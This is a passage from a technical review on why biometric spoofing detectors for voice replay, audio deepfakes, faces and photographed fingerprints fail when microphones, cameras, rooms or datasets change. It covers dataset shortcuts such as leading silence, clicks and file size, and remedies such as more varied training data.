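where c is the speed of sound, 343 metres per second. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection*, give a spacing of about 46.5 mm for one of the ReMASC arrays. At that spacing, a voice from 30° to one side has a delay of 68 millionths of a second. On a pair of microphones half as far apart, the same delay would mean a voice from 90°. A detector that learned directions from the first pair would misjudge them on the second.

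When microphones are more than half a wavelength apart, sounds from different directions can produce the same measurement. This is called spatial aliasing, and it begins at a frequency of c ÷ 2d, where c is the speed of sound and d is the microphone spacing. The limit is about 3.7 kHz for a spacing of 46.5 mm and will differ for arrays with other spacings.

Cameras leave traces too. A lens may blur and darken the corners of a picture and bend straight lines near its edges. The phone's software then adjusts the colours and sharpens outlines. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each, which can leave a faint grid. Each sensor pixel also responds slightly differently to light, and *Fingerprinting Smartphones Based on Microphone Characteristics from Environment Affected Recordings* (Berdich, Groza and colleagues) mentions forensic methods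 that identify individual cameras by this pattern. Face detectors that use colour and fine texture therefore rely on details that the camera has altered.

### How a detector comes to depend on a device

Suppose a replay detector is trained only on recordings from one microphone. At 200 Hz, where many loudspeakers are weak, genuine speech in those recordings averages −20 dB and replays average −23 dB, so the detector sets its threshold at −21.5 dB. Another microphone of the same make and model might be 2 dB less sensitive at 200 Hz. Average genuine speech would then measure −22 dB, and the detector would reject it. If the microphone were instead 2 dB more sensitive, average replays would measure −21 dB and be accepted. Real detectors combine evidence from many frequencies, but a different microphone may change the levels at many of them at once.

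Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Channel Effects for Synthetic Voice Spoofing Countermeasure Systems*, measured how recording devices affect three detectors of synthetic speech. They trained the detectors on ASVspoof 2019, whose genuine speech all comes from a single collection. They then convolved the test recordings with the impulse responses of 12 devices, one at a time, without adding noise, room echo or compression.

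| Detector | EER, original test | Average EER, 12 devices | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 3.25% | 27.75% | 7.44 points |
| ResNet | 5.23% | 48.78% | 18.80 points |
| ResNet-OC | 2.29% | 40.46% | 11.22 points |

Real and fake speech went through the same simulated device each time, so the detectors could not use the device to tell them apart. The high EERs show that the detectors had lost much of their ability to separate real speech from fake, even though the speakers, words and synthesisers had not changed.

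The traces of synthesis were still there, however. When ResNet-OC was retrained with ten of the device responses and tested on the other two, its EER fell from 54.98% to 3.58% on one and from 49.17% to 4.41% on the other. The original detector had apparently learned to recognise those traces only in the kind of recording it was trained on.

Actually changing the dataset had a similar effect. ResNet-OC's EER was 26.30% on ASVspoof 2015 and 41.66% on a voice conversion dataset from 2020. Most fakes still received low scores, but genuine speech scored much lower than it had on ASVspoof 2019. At the old threshold, the detector would therefore err mostly by rejecting real people, as some products did on particular phones in the Homeland Security test. Retraining with the device responses reduced the two EERs to 16.25% and 30.51%. Unfamiliar devices probably explain part of the original increase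 in EER, but the datasets also differ in their attacks and languages.

### ReMASC: four arrays recording together

Simulated devices leave out some effects of real ones, such as differences in the number of microphones. For *ReMASC*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2019) recorded 50 people speaking commands to four real microphone arrays of the kind used in smart speakers. They mounted the arrays on one stand and recorded with all four at once.

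| Array | Microphones | Layout | Sampling rate | Bit depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 (Google AIY) | 2 | Line | 44.1 kHz | 16 |
| D2 (ReSpeaker 4 Linear) | 4 | Line | 44.1 kHz | 16 |
| D3 (ReSpeaker V2) | 6 | Hexagon | 44.1 kHz | 32 |
| D4 (Amlogic 113X1) | 7 | Hexagon and centre | 16 kHz | 16 |

The four places were an outdoor plaza with traffic and wind, a quiet study room, a lounge with music or television playing, and a car. The team used 18 combinations of array and talker positions in the study room, but kept both positions fixed in the lounge. In the car, people read each command twice, once with the car parked and the engine off and once with the car moving.

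To prepare the replays, participants held two small recorders while they spoke. The team later played these recordings to the arrays through two loudspeakers, a pair of headphones and an iPod. In the car, the team also used the car's audio system. Some replays used synthetic speech instead. ReMASC has 9,240 genuine recordings and 45,472 replays, counting each array's recording separately.

The arrays recorded at the same time, so any difference between them comes from the equipment or from their slightly different positions on the stand. Differences between places are harder to explain, because only three people took part more than once and a new place nearly always means new people.

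In *Detecting Replay Attacks Using Multi-Channel Audio*, Gong, Yang and Poellabauer (2020) trained a separate neural network for each microphone array because the arrays differed in hardware and layout. They compared networks that used one microphone with networks that used all of them. As a control, they fed copies of the first microphone's signal into the multi-microphone network, which kept the network the same size but removed any information about direction.

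| Input | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One microphone | 16.6% | 23.7% | 23.7% | 27.5% |
| Copies of one microphone | 16.0% | 23.2% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| All microphones | 14.9% | 15.4% | 16.5% | 19.8% |

(The figures are EERs.)

The copies helped very little, so most of the improvement must come from differences between the microphones' signals. These differences are attractive for security because an attacker can edit a recording but has much less control over when the sound reaches each microphone. However, they depend on the array's layout.

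Within each array, using more microphones lowered the EER, but D4, the array with the most microphones, had the highest EER. This may be because D4's low sampling rate means it records nothing above 8 kHz. D1's low EER isn't directly comparable with the others, because D1 crashed during data collection and has no genuine recordings from the study room.

### A new array in the same room

In *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection*, Neri and Virtanen (2025) used only the study-room recordings, so the room stayed the same while the microphones changed. They left out D1 because of the missing speech. Their detector was M-ALRAD, which they introduced in *Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer* (2025). For every moment and frequency, M-ALRAD calculates a weight for each microphone and adds the weighted signals. A second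 network then decides whether the combined sound is live speech or a replay. M-ALRAD uses only the first second of each recording.

When M-ALRAD was trained on one microphone and tested on another, it did better if both belonged to the same array. If they belonged to different arrays, the EER was often 50% or more, which is no better than guessing.

Frequency response is a likely cause of the failures between D2 and D3. On D3, the average spectra had strong peaks at different frequencies for different microphones, and transfer was relatively poor even between microphones in that array. Microphone spacing can't be the cause here, because a recording from a single microphone contains no information about the delay between two. Sampling rate can't explain the failures either, since both D2 and D3 were recorded at 44.1 kHz.

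The researchers then repeated the test with two, three and four microphones. Errors fell when training and test used the same microphones, but transfer between arrays remained poor. With three microphones, a detector trained on D2 still did no better than chance on D4. Results were somewhat better with four microphones, where a detector trained on D2 did better than chance on D3. D4 was harder, which the researchers attribute to its sampling rate.

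This paper uses two terms inconsistently. The abstract correctly uses "intra-device" to mean within one array and "inter-device" to mean between arrays. Section III-B swaps them, calling two microphones on D2 an "inter-device" pair and reporting that "intra-device" results are worse than guessing. Read literally, that passage gives the opposite of the paper's finding.

Neri and Virtanen took detectors trained on one microphone array and continued training them on between 30 seconds and 50 minutes of recordings from another. With about ten minutes of recordings, the EER matched that of a detector trained only on the new array, whether the detector used one microphone or up to four.

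The new recordings came from the same study room and the same playback equipment, so the detector didn't have to adapt to a new place or a new kind of loudspeaker. The recordings also needed labels, and the paper doesn't report how many were replays. A company launching a new smart speaker could easily make ten minutes of recordings in its laboratory, but a bank whose customers use hundreds of phone models would have much more work to do and would have to repeat it as new models appeared.

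### A new place with familiar arrays

The M-ALRAD paper also tested the detector in places it hadn't trained on. For each array, the researchers trained it on three of the four places and tested it on the fourth, then averaged the results over the arrays. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (Neri and Virtanen, 2026) ran the same test on a smaller detector that measures how much sound arrives from each of 3,731 directions. The third detector in the table is the CQCC baseline from the original ReMASC paper, which uses one microphone.

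| Detector | Test place in training? | Plaza | Study room | Lounge | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQCC (2019) | Yes | 13.5% | 17.4% | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| CQCC (2019) | No | 19.9% | 39.9% | 34.6% | 48.9% |
| M-ALRAD (2025) | Yes | 8.1% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 14.0% |
| M-ALRAD (2025) | No | 13.8% | 20.3% | 15.1% | 24.2% |
| Acoustic maps (2026) | Yes | 13.9% | 19.2% | 11.9% | 21.7% |
| Acoustic maps (2026) | No | 27.1% | 41.6% | 28.3% | 43.2% |

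(The figures are EERs.)

M-ALRAD usually did worse with an unfamiliar microphone array than in an unfamiliar place. Its EER was 14% to 24% in an unfamiliar place, but often 50% or more with an unfamiliar array in a familiar room.

The comparison somewhat favours the new place, because M-ALRAD had trained on three places but only one array, so its training data could show how echo and background noise vary but not how microphones do. A fairer test would be to train the detector on three of the arrays, using the same number of microphones from each, and test it on the fourth. OULU-NPU's protocol 3 does something similar with phone cameras, and recent face detectors trained on five phones have ACERs of about 1% on the sixth.

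The test can exaggerate the effect of a new place. The people usually change with the place, and leaving out the study room removes nearly half of all recordings from training. This loss of training data may partly explain why M-ALRAD's EER rose most in the study room, from 5.8% to 20.3%.

The ranking also doesn't hold for every detector. Three detectors with hand-designed features had EERs of 9% to 10% in the car when their training data included car recordings, and about 50% when it didn't. The acoustic-map detector also performed close to chance in the car and the study room. It relies on the directions of sounds, which depend on reflections from nearby surfaces as well as on the array. Even if these directions are hard for an attacker to forge, they can change when an honest user moves the device to another room.

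*Domain-Incremental Learning for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection* (Neri, 2026) studies how a detector can learn new places one after another. Neri used array D2 throughout and changed only the place, and points out that using several arrays would have mixed the effect of the device with that of the place.

Two other tests changed both together. Gong and colleagues trained the CQCC detector on RedDots Replayed, an older dataset recorded indoors at close range. Its EER was 23.9% on that dataset but between 39.6% and 49.0% in the four ReMASC places. In the simulation study, Neri and Virtanen trained M-ALRAD on artificial recordings that copied the layout of each ReMASC array. The EER was 10% to 14% on simulated test recordings but 32% to 60% on real ones, so copying the layout wasn't enough to make the detector work as well on real recordings.

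The simulation gave every microphone a perfectly flat frequency response, which real microphones don't have. It also simplified the rooms and noise and placed talkers almost directly in front of the array, so the errors can't all be attributed to the flat response. Averaged over the four arrays, adding the phase differences between neighbouring microphones lowered the EER on the plaza from 53.6% to 46.1%. Adding the loudness of each microphone at each frequency instead raised it to 55.2%. The researchers suggest that phase differences transfer better because they depend mainly on the microphone layout, which the simulation had copied.

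### Photographs of fingertips

Phones can also capture fingerprints by photographing a fingertip. Priesnitz, Casula and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile Contactless Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, tested four neural networks that classify the finger in such a photograph as real or fake. All the training attacks came from COLFISPOOF, a database with 72 kinds of fake, including printouts, silicone and modelling clay. The researchers paired it with each of three databases of genuine fingers in turn.

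When one group of attacks, such as all the printouts, was left out of training, the best networks had detection equal error rates (D-EERs) below 0.1%. On a newly captured database, UniCa-HDA, the lowest D-EER was 4.14%, from combining the scores of several networks. The best single network had a D-EER of 5.99%.

The 4.14% combines the effects of a new environment and a new, more realistic attack. A new camera does not explain the increase, because the team recorded UniCa-HDA with the same capture set-up as HDA, the genuine database used for training in that test. COLFISPOOF's fakes carry artificial ridge patterns, whereas the team made UniCa-HDA's by moulding thin overlays from participants' real fingers and colouring them to match each person's skin.

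A different capture procedure caused a larger increase in error. The other two databases of genuine fingers contain pictures from phones' ordinary camera apps, whereas an automated fingerprint system captured and processed the COLFISPOOF attacks. After training with either of those two databases, the best D-EER on UniCa-HDA was 15.04%, and the networks classified most of UniCa-HDA's genuine fingers as fakes.

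Priesnitz and colleagues conclude that the networks can't generalise to new capture devices. A more specific explanation is that the networks may have learned to recognise the capture procedure, because in the training data camera-app pictures were always genuine and automatically captured ones were always attacks. They would then reject the real fingers in UniCa-HDA because an automated system captured them. Recognising the procedure could also have contributed to the very low D-EERs in the earlier tests, since the system that captured every other attack also captured the held-out printouts.

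## When recording conditions give away the label

Two of the fingerprint training sets contained a shortcut, because the capture procedure predicted whether a finger was real only as a result of how the researchers had assembled the data. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* uses the term for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more demanding tests. The best-documented cases come from voice datasets, where researchers have removed a suspected cue from the recordings and measured how much a detector's errors rose.

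### A phone that stands in for the attack

Let C be a recording condition, such as the use of a particular phone. Suppose that a share *a* of attacks and a share *b* of genuine recordings have this condition. C is correlated with the label whenever *a* and *b* differ. A program that rejects every recording with C and accepts all the others has

APCER = 1 − a, BPCER = b and ACER = ½ × (1 − a + b)

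If a laboratory records 500 live people with phone A and 500 attacks with phone B, a program that labels every phone B recording an attack will make no errors. Putting different people in the training and test sets wouldn't expose the problem, because both sets would come from the same two phones.

Outside the laboratory, customers and attackers use both phones. If 30% of each group use phone B, BPCER is 30% and APCER is 70%. As long as the share is the same for both groups, ACER is 50%, so the program does no better than guessing. An attacker who worked out the rule would use phone A and always succeed. (The single-phone replays in MAVS are a milder case if the live recordings include that phone.)

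Real detectors usually combine a shortcut with real evidence. Suppose that traces of the attack give live recordings a mean score of 1 and attacks a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector has also learned to add 2 points for phone A and subtract 2 for phone B. The mean scores are then

| | Phone A | Phone B |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 3 | −1 |
| Attack | 1 | −3 |

All the laboratory's live recordings come from phone A and all its attacks come from phone B, so the detector's measured error rate is 0.1% at a threshold of 0. In use, the detector would reject 84% of live people on phone B and accept 84% of attacks on phone A. A detector that ignored the phone would have an error rate of 16% in every case, so it would look much worse in the laboratory but make far fewer errors on the two combinations missing there.

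In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) call a recording characteristic a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data and the detector has learned to use it. In ordinary domain shift, by contrast, the surroundings change and make the task harder for almost any detector. For example, street noise can hide the traces of synthesis even if it was equally common in real and fake training speech. Both problems raise errors on a new dataset, so the rise alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

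### Silence, clicks and dialling tones in ASVspoof 2017

The genuine speech in ASVspoof 2017 came from RedDots, a collection that volunteers recorded on Android phones. Contributors made the replays by playing these files through loudspeakers and re-recording them. Some of the genuine files began with a run of samples that were exactly zero. Re-recording turned these zeros into faint noise, so only genuine files kept them.

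In *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Chettri and Sturm found that detectors were using the silence at the start of recordings. Like the voice detectors tested on MAVS, theirs compared each short slice, or frame, of a recording with one statistical model of genuine speech and another of replay attacks. In one genuine file, the replay model gave a few of the opening frames an extremely low probability. When they copied frames from this file into every test file, the EER of their best detector rose from 14.82% to 44.44%. When they instead cut the first 60 milliseconds from the test files, the EER rose to 17.98%, so the silence had probably been improving the result by about 3 percentage points.

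The organisers released a corrected dataset in February 2018. In *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0*, Delgado, Todisco and colleagues report that the baseline detector's EER fell only slightly, from 24.77% to 23.44%. This is weak evidence that the silence had been harmless, because the baseline uses CQCC features, and Chettri and Sturm's CQCC detector was the one least affected by the copied frames (17.78% to 18.71%). Delgado and colleagues caution that other detectors may behave differently.

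Version 2.0 also came with details of how contributors made each replay. They used 26 playback devices, 25 recording devices and 26 environments, including balconies, offices, a studio and three set-ups in which a cable connected the player directly to the recorder. They used these in 61 combinations. The training set has three of them and the evaluation set has 57. Researchers can use the details to break down errors by room or device, although the contributors didn't test every device in every room.

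The corrected recordings still had other cues near the start. In *Analysing the Predictions of a CNN-Based Replay Spoofing Detection System*, Chettri, Mishra and colleagues divided each four-second input to a neural network into ten parts and blanked out different combinations to see which parts affected the decision. For all 1,504 training replays that the network identified with more than 70% confidence, the most influential part was the first or the last. The network's software repeated short recordings to fill four seconds, so the last part could contain material from the start. Replacing the first and last parts of the correctly detected replays with the opening of one genuine recording raised the evaluation EER from 10.6% to 29.76%.

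For *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems* (Chettri, Benetos and Sturm, 2020), the researchers went through the training recordings by ear and by eye. They found these cues at the start:

| Cue | Genuine recordings | Replays |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt click | 36.4% | 2.5% |
| More than 10 ms of exact zeros | 19.1% | 0% |
| Dialling tone | 0% | 45.6% |

The tones were left over from the collection procedure. Contributors had joined several genuine recordings into one file, separated by tones, and later used the tones to split the replayed version. Genuine recordings were also more likely to start with a pause, while most training replays had speech within the first 300 milliseconds.

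Chettri and colleagues then edited the test recordings and ran five trained detectors on them with fixed thresholds. Removing the opening click made the most sensitive detector reject 23% of the affected genuine evaluation recordings it had previously accepted. Removing the dialling tone changed the decision on at most 2.2% of the affected replays. The detectors hardly used the tone, even though it identified almost half of the training replays. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't show that a detector relies on a cue.

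Removing everything before and after the speech had a larger effect, raising BPCER on the evaluation set by 22 to 40 percentage points. Adding a 100-millisecond click to the start of correctly detected replays raised APCER by 15 to 48 points. The researchers added the click to the finished file, but someone replaying a voice to a real microphone would need a click that still worked after passing through the loudspeaker and the room.

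Finally, the researchers retrained the detectors on speech alone, along with a sixth detector that judges each frame separately. The table gives EERs on the evaluation set. For the "with click" columns, they trimmed every test recording to the speech and then added the click.

| Detector | Original | Original, with click | Retrained | Retrained, with click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer neural network | 10.7% | 36.19% | 14.58% | 18.01% |
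| Four-layer neural network | 13.4% | 22.6% | 14.77% | 20.96% |
| i-vector, cosine distance | 14.8% | 18.13% | 18.89% | 19.11% |
| i-vector, support vector machine | 15.6% | 18.84% | 19.26% | 19.33% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 13.7% | 22.48% | 18.29% | 19.65% |
| Frame-by-frame neural network | 28.95% | 31.46% | 15.94% | 17.91% |

The nine-layer network had the lowest EER before retraining and by far the highest once the click was added. Anyone choosing a detector by the original benchmark would have picked the one that depended most on the flaws.

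The simulated replays of ASVspoof 2019 had a similar problem. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) reports that many detectors exploited silence at the end of the recordings.

### Pauses in synthetic speech

Text-to-speech programs usually produce speech with no silence at either end, because their developers trim it from the training recordings. People reading into a microphone pause before they start. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, tested how well this difference predicts the label in ASVspoof 2019's synthetic-speech data. They trained a small neural network on only the length of each recording's opening silence, and it reached an equal error rate (EER) of 15.12%.

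Detectors that analysed the whole recording also depended on the silence. One network's EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32% when the researchers trimmed both ends of the test recordings. RawNet2's EER rose from 3.61% to 15.50% when they removed the silence before training.

The ASVspoof organisers tested this in 2021 by hiding recordings without non-speech segments among the evaluation data. According to *ASVspoof 2021*, the ten best systems generally did worse on these recordings in all three tasks. In the two tasks with synthetic speech, error increased most for text-to-speech. Voice conversion, which changes one person's recorded voice into another's, keeps the long pauses of the original recording, so pause length is less useful for detecting it.

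Removing every pause also increased errors in the replay task, even though replaying a recording doesn't change the length of its pauses. The detectors may have been using the noise and echo in the pauses. But removing the pauses also shortens a recording and leaves abrupt joins, which could have caused some of the errors.

Rubio and colleagues instead added four seconds of silence or noise to each recording. When they added silence to the end of the fakes, the detection cost of one version of their detector rose from 0.004 to about 0.18 at a fixed threshold. This cost combines missed fakes with rejections of genuine speech. Only the fakes had changed, so the cost rose because the detector accepted fakes it had caught before.

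The study reports such changes relative to the original cost, which makes the more accurate version look extremely fragile, with an increase of 44 times its original cost. A less accurate version's cost increased by only 1.4 times its original value, from 0.109 to about 0.26, but still ended up higher than the more accurate version's. Adding silence at the start had an even larger effect on the more accurate version, but this result is harder to interpret because the detector analyses only about four seconds of sound. If the software cut the recording to length after adding the silence, almost no speech would have been left.

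Adding training data can make this shortcut stronger. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 trimmed pauses and equalised loudness in the evaluation data but not in the training data. Rubio and colleagues found that adding this training data to the 2019 set increased the difference in pauses between genuine and fake speech.

### The same attacks with different genuine speech

The 2021 deepfake task used genuine speech from three sources. One was ASVspoof 2019, which also supplied the training data. The other two were the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020 (VCC), which the detectors had not trained on. The organisers calculated EERs for different combinations of genuine speech and attacks:

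| Genuine speech | Attacks | Best system | RawNet2 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.33% | 6.21% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | VCC 2018 and 2020 | 0.60% | 3.09% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | All | 0.55% | 3.56% |
| VCC 2020 | All | 16.98% | 31.48% |
| VCC 2018 | All | 23.39% | 34.44% |

The attacks are identical in the last three rows, so they can't have caused the best system's EER to rise from 0.55% to 23.39%. Changing the attacks while keeping the familiar genuine speech barely affected the best system, and the baseline did better on the unfamiliar attacks.

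The best system gave similar scores to attacks from all three sources, but it scored genuine speech from the VCC datasets well below genuine speech from ASVspoof 2019. It had apparently learned to recognise ASVspoof 2019's genuine speech and treated real people recorded elsewhere as closer to fakes. With a threshold set on the 2019 data, most of the extra errors would be rejections of real people.

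The organisers suspected that pauses were partly responsible, so they scored each recording by the share of it that contained no speech. With ASVspoof 2019's genuine speech, this gave an EER of 10.36% against all the attacks. With genuine speech from VCC 2018 and 2020, the EERs were 44.17% and 51.14%, about the same as guessing. The same score also separated genuine ASVspoof recordings from genuine VCC 2018 recordings, with an EER of 11.90%.

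Pauses can't be the whole explanation. On ASVspoof 2019's own genuine speech and attacks, the share of non-speech gave an EER of 24.98%, compared with 0.33% for the best system, so that system must have used a lot of other information. The three sources also differ in their speakers and recording set-ups, and the analysis doesn't separate these from the pauses.

### Nine kinds of genuine speech and 164 synthesisers

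*Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* turns this kind of comparison into a standard test. The researchers collected nine types of genuine speech and fakes from 164 synthesisers, then calculated an EER for each pairing of speech type and synthesiser, which gave 1,476 EERs per detector.

They kept the pairs separate because a large group of recordings can dominate a pooled equal error rate. In one of their examples, the threshold that equalised the errors was −3.78 for one test set and 1.95 for another. Combining the two sets gave a threshold of −3.67, so the smaller set had little effect on it.

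For each kind of genuine speech *k*, they summarise the results over all synthesisers *m* by the average and by the maximum:

mEER(k) = maximum over m of EER(k, m)

The maximum represents an attacker who chooses the synthesiser that the detector handles worst. The researchers keep the maxima for the nine kinds of speech separate because a service that checks news reports, for example, should give the most weight to genuine news speech.

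They tested three detectors, Wav2Vec-Conformer, Wav2Vec-TCM and Wav2Vec-SCL. The table gives their EERs in that order.

| Genuine speech | Average EER | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings, headset microphones | 11%, 14%, 7% | 95%, 93%, 73% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 11%, 14%, 14% | 94%, 88%, 90% |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5%, 4%, 3% | 85%, 83%, 43% |
| Audiobooks, noisy or accented | 8%, 6%, 10% | 86%, 84%, 69% |
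| News sentences (VCTK) | 1%, 1%, 1% | 40%, 45%, 31% |
| Interviews (FakeAVCeleb) | 20%, 15%, 12% | 98%, 98%, 75% |
| Social media | 12%, 9%, 8% | 93%, 92%, 65% |
| Emotional speech | 7%, 7%, 4% | 91%, 92%, 57% |
| Interviews (AV-Deepfake-1M) | 22%, 15%, 12% | 98%, 99%, 72% |

Wav2Vec-Conformer's average EER ranged from 1% to 22% when only the genuine speech changed and the 164 synthesisers stayed the same. All three detectors did best on VCTK. They had all trained on ASVspoof 2019, which was built from VCTK, so the result matches the 2021 finding about familiar genuine speech.

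The researchers suggest that the interviews were difficult because celebrities may speak quickly and in noisy public places. The interviews also differ from VCTK in speakers, equipment and processing, so noise is only one possible cause. The two sets of meeting recordings allow a more controlled comparison because they cover the same meetings with different microphones. Moving from the headsets to the distant microphone raised Wav2Vec-SCL's average EER from 7% to 14% but left the other two detectors' averages unchanged.

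At an EER of 98%, the detector's scores are almost completely reversed. The highest of 164 estimates will be somewhat too high when some of them rest on few recordings, but chance can't plausibly explain values near 98%. The average is more informative for an ordinary attacker who doesn't know which synthesiser to choose.

Each of the 1,476 EERs has its own threshold, so also reporting BPCER for each kind of genuine speech at a single fixed threshold would help.

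### File size in audio-visual deepfake data

File size can help reveal which videos in a dataset are fake. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) scored videos using only file size, giving larger files higher fake scores. This achieved an AUC of 70.13% on the validation set of the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge.

Longer videos take up more space, so the researchers also divided file size by duration, which raised the AUC to 91.20%. That would correspond to an EER of about 17% if the scores followed bell curves. File size per second reached an AUC of 85.76% on FakeAVCeleb, the source of one set of interviews in the cross-testing study. On a third dataset, DFDC, file size alone gave 49.97%, no better than guessing.

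The pattern carried over between datasets. A simple classifier trained on file size and duration in FakeAVCeleb had an AUC of 86.52% on the 1M data. A good result on a second dataset therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, because both datasets may contain the same one.

The study doesn't establish why the fake files are larger. The makers of both datasets created fakes from existing videos, and saving a video again with different settings can change its file size. The study also doesn't show that deepfake detectors use the size difference. Detectors normally analyse the decoded pictures and sound, and Astrid and Foteinopoulou leave open whether the cause of the size difference also left traces there.

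### When noise is real evidence of a replay

A recording condition that predicts the label can be a real sign of an attack rather than an artefact. Replayed voices tend to pick up more noise and echo than live ones, and ignoring this would discard some of the best evidence a replay detector has.

The ASVspoof 2017 metadata give some support to this argument. Delgado and colleagues found an EER of 16.68% for replays from the noisiest environments, 18.73% for medium noise and 21.86% for the quietest. They conclude that background noise and reverberation are reliable indicators of replay. But this comparison varies only the noise in the replays, so it doesn't show whether the detector would also reject a live person speaking in a canteen. If it would, noise wouldn't be a reliable indicator in use.

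Another result from Delgado and colleagues suggests that some effects of rooms and devices misled the replay detector. They normalised each recording by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes much of the constant effect of a microphone or room. The EER fell from 23.97% to 15.33%, and adding a measure of energy reduced it to 12.24%. They explain that the volunteers' phones differed from one another, so a recording could sound unusual without being a replay.

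The ASVspoof organisers accept the sound within pauses as evidence but not the length of the pauses, which depends on how someone edited the file. Müller and colleagues draw the same distinction. An attacker can also cut the pauses out, so even the sound within them may offer little protection.

In an experiment by Müller and colleagues, trimming the silence raised the equal error rates of three networks by 19 to 21 percentage points when they analysed whole recordings. When the networks received random 2.4-second slices, which made the length of the silence much harder to use, trimming raised the rates by only 4 to 7 points. Most of the benefit of silence in whole recordings therefore probably came from its length or position. However, the slices sometimes missed the silence, so this comparison may underestimate the value of its content.

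The exact zeros in ASVspoof 2017 are a borderline case, since replaying a file destroys them. They were still an artefact, because the replays went through different recording equipment from the genuine speech. In a real attack, a bank's app would record both the customer and the replay, so any zeros it put at the start of its recordings would appear in both.

Whether a cue is legitimate also depends on what the detector is supposed to find. In ReplayDF, a re-recorded human voice counts as genuine, so echo from a second room is not evidence of a fake.

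### Separating a real cue from an artefact

The easiest test is to predict the label from the suspected condition alone, as researchers did with silence and file size. An EER well below 50% shows that a detector could use the condition, but it doesn't show that any detector actually uses it.

To find out whether a trained detector uses a recording cue that gives away the label, researchers can edit the cue in the test recordings and keep the threshold fixed. They should both remove the cue from genuine recordings and add it to attacks, since a detector may respond to only one of these changes. The edit must not alter the traces of the attack. For example, filtering out high frequencies could raise errors by hiding the traces of synthesis, even if the detector doesn't use the cue. A similar edit to an unimportant part of the recording would help check whether the editing itself is causing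 the errors.

Researchers can also plant a cue deliberately. They could add a faint tone to every attack in the training data, then add it only to genuine speech in the test data. A detector that had learned to rely on the tone would perform worse than chance. This experiment measures how readily a type of detector learns shortcuts, but not which shortcuts it has learned from an existing dataset.

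The most convincing test requires new recordings of live people and attacks under both conditions. With the mean scores from such a test, researchers can calculate

effect of the attack = ½ × [(live_A − attack_A) + (live_B − attack_B)]

effect of the condition = ½ × [(live_A − live_B) + (attack_A − attack_B)]

In the two-phone example, the attack changes the score by 2 points and the phone changes it by 4. The laboratory's original recordings showed only the total difference of 6 points between live people on phone A and attacks on phone B, and no analysis of those scores alone could have separated the two effects.

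For background noise, A could be a quiet office and B a canteen. If live people score much lower in the canteen, the detector is treating noise as a sign of replay and will wrongly reject more customers who call from there. If their scores hold up while replays still score low in both places, the detector is responding to something that the replay adds.

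## Training detectors for conditions they have not met

Developers can diagnose a detector's failure by testing it on recordings of live people and attacks under both the old and new conditions. The main remedies differ in what data they need from the new condition and which kinds of failure they can correct.

| Remedy | Needs from the new condition | Corrects a score shift? | Restores lost separation? |
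|---|---|---|---|
| More varied training data | Nothing, if similar recordings exist | Often | Often, if the clues survive |
| Domain generalisation | Nothing, but several labelled sources | Often | Sometimes |
| Pretrained networks | Nothing | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Adaptation | Recordings, with or without labels | Yes | Sometimes |
| New threshold | Scores of live people and attacks | Yes | No |
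| Retaken sample | A user who can improve the conditions | Yes | Yes, if the new sample has the missing detail |

### Recording more phones and more kinds of light

The most direct remedy is to record data in the missing conditions. Ramoly, Komaty and colleagues did this in *A Novel and Responsible Dataset for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, which describes SOTERIA, a face dataset from 2024. Its 70 volunteers attended two sessions about three weeks apart. Each time, they filmed themselves with both cameras of five phones, with and without a hygienic mask, in normal indoor light, in dim indoor light and outdoors with light from the side. Each volunteer therefore made 60 recordings per session, for a total of 8,400. Idiap's download page, *SOTERIA*, lists nine phones instead of five, so anyone planning to hold out a phone should first check which phone made each recording.

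The team also made more than 24,000 attacks with prints, phones, a television and a projector. All of them took place indoors, so a detector trained on SOTERIA could learn to treat outdoor light as a sign of a live person.

To test the dataset, Ramoly and colleagues trained the neural network DeepPixBiS separately on SOTERIA, OULU-NPU and the older Replay-Mobile dataset. They then ran all three versions on 20,000 sessions from a commercial identity-checking service, about 1,000 of which were attacks. The table shows the share of each attack type that each version missed at the threshold where its two overall error rates were equal.

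| Attack | Trained on SOTERIA | Trained on OULU-NPU | Trained on Replay-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 17.9% | 28.5% | 45.5% |
| Identity document | 4.1% | 7.7% | 57.2% |
| Photo on phone | 8.2% | 21.9% | 39.2% |
| Photo on monitor | 16.7% | 38.9% | 25.0% |
| Video on phone | 12.2% | 21.7% | 33.9% |
| Video on monitor | 12.5% | 29.2% | 20.8% |

Training on SOTERIA gave the best result for every attack type, although the monitor figures come from only about 60 attacks. The test doesn't show how much the lighting and phones contributed, because SOTERIA's training set is also much larger, with about 3,600 live videos from 30 people, and has more kinds of attack.

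Even the SOTERIA version had an EER of 10.61%. When its threshold was set to miss only 1% of attacks, it rejected 55.81% of live customers. Changing the threshold can't solve this, because the scores of live people and attacks overlap too much.

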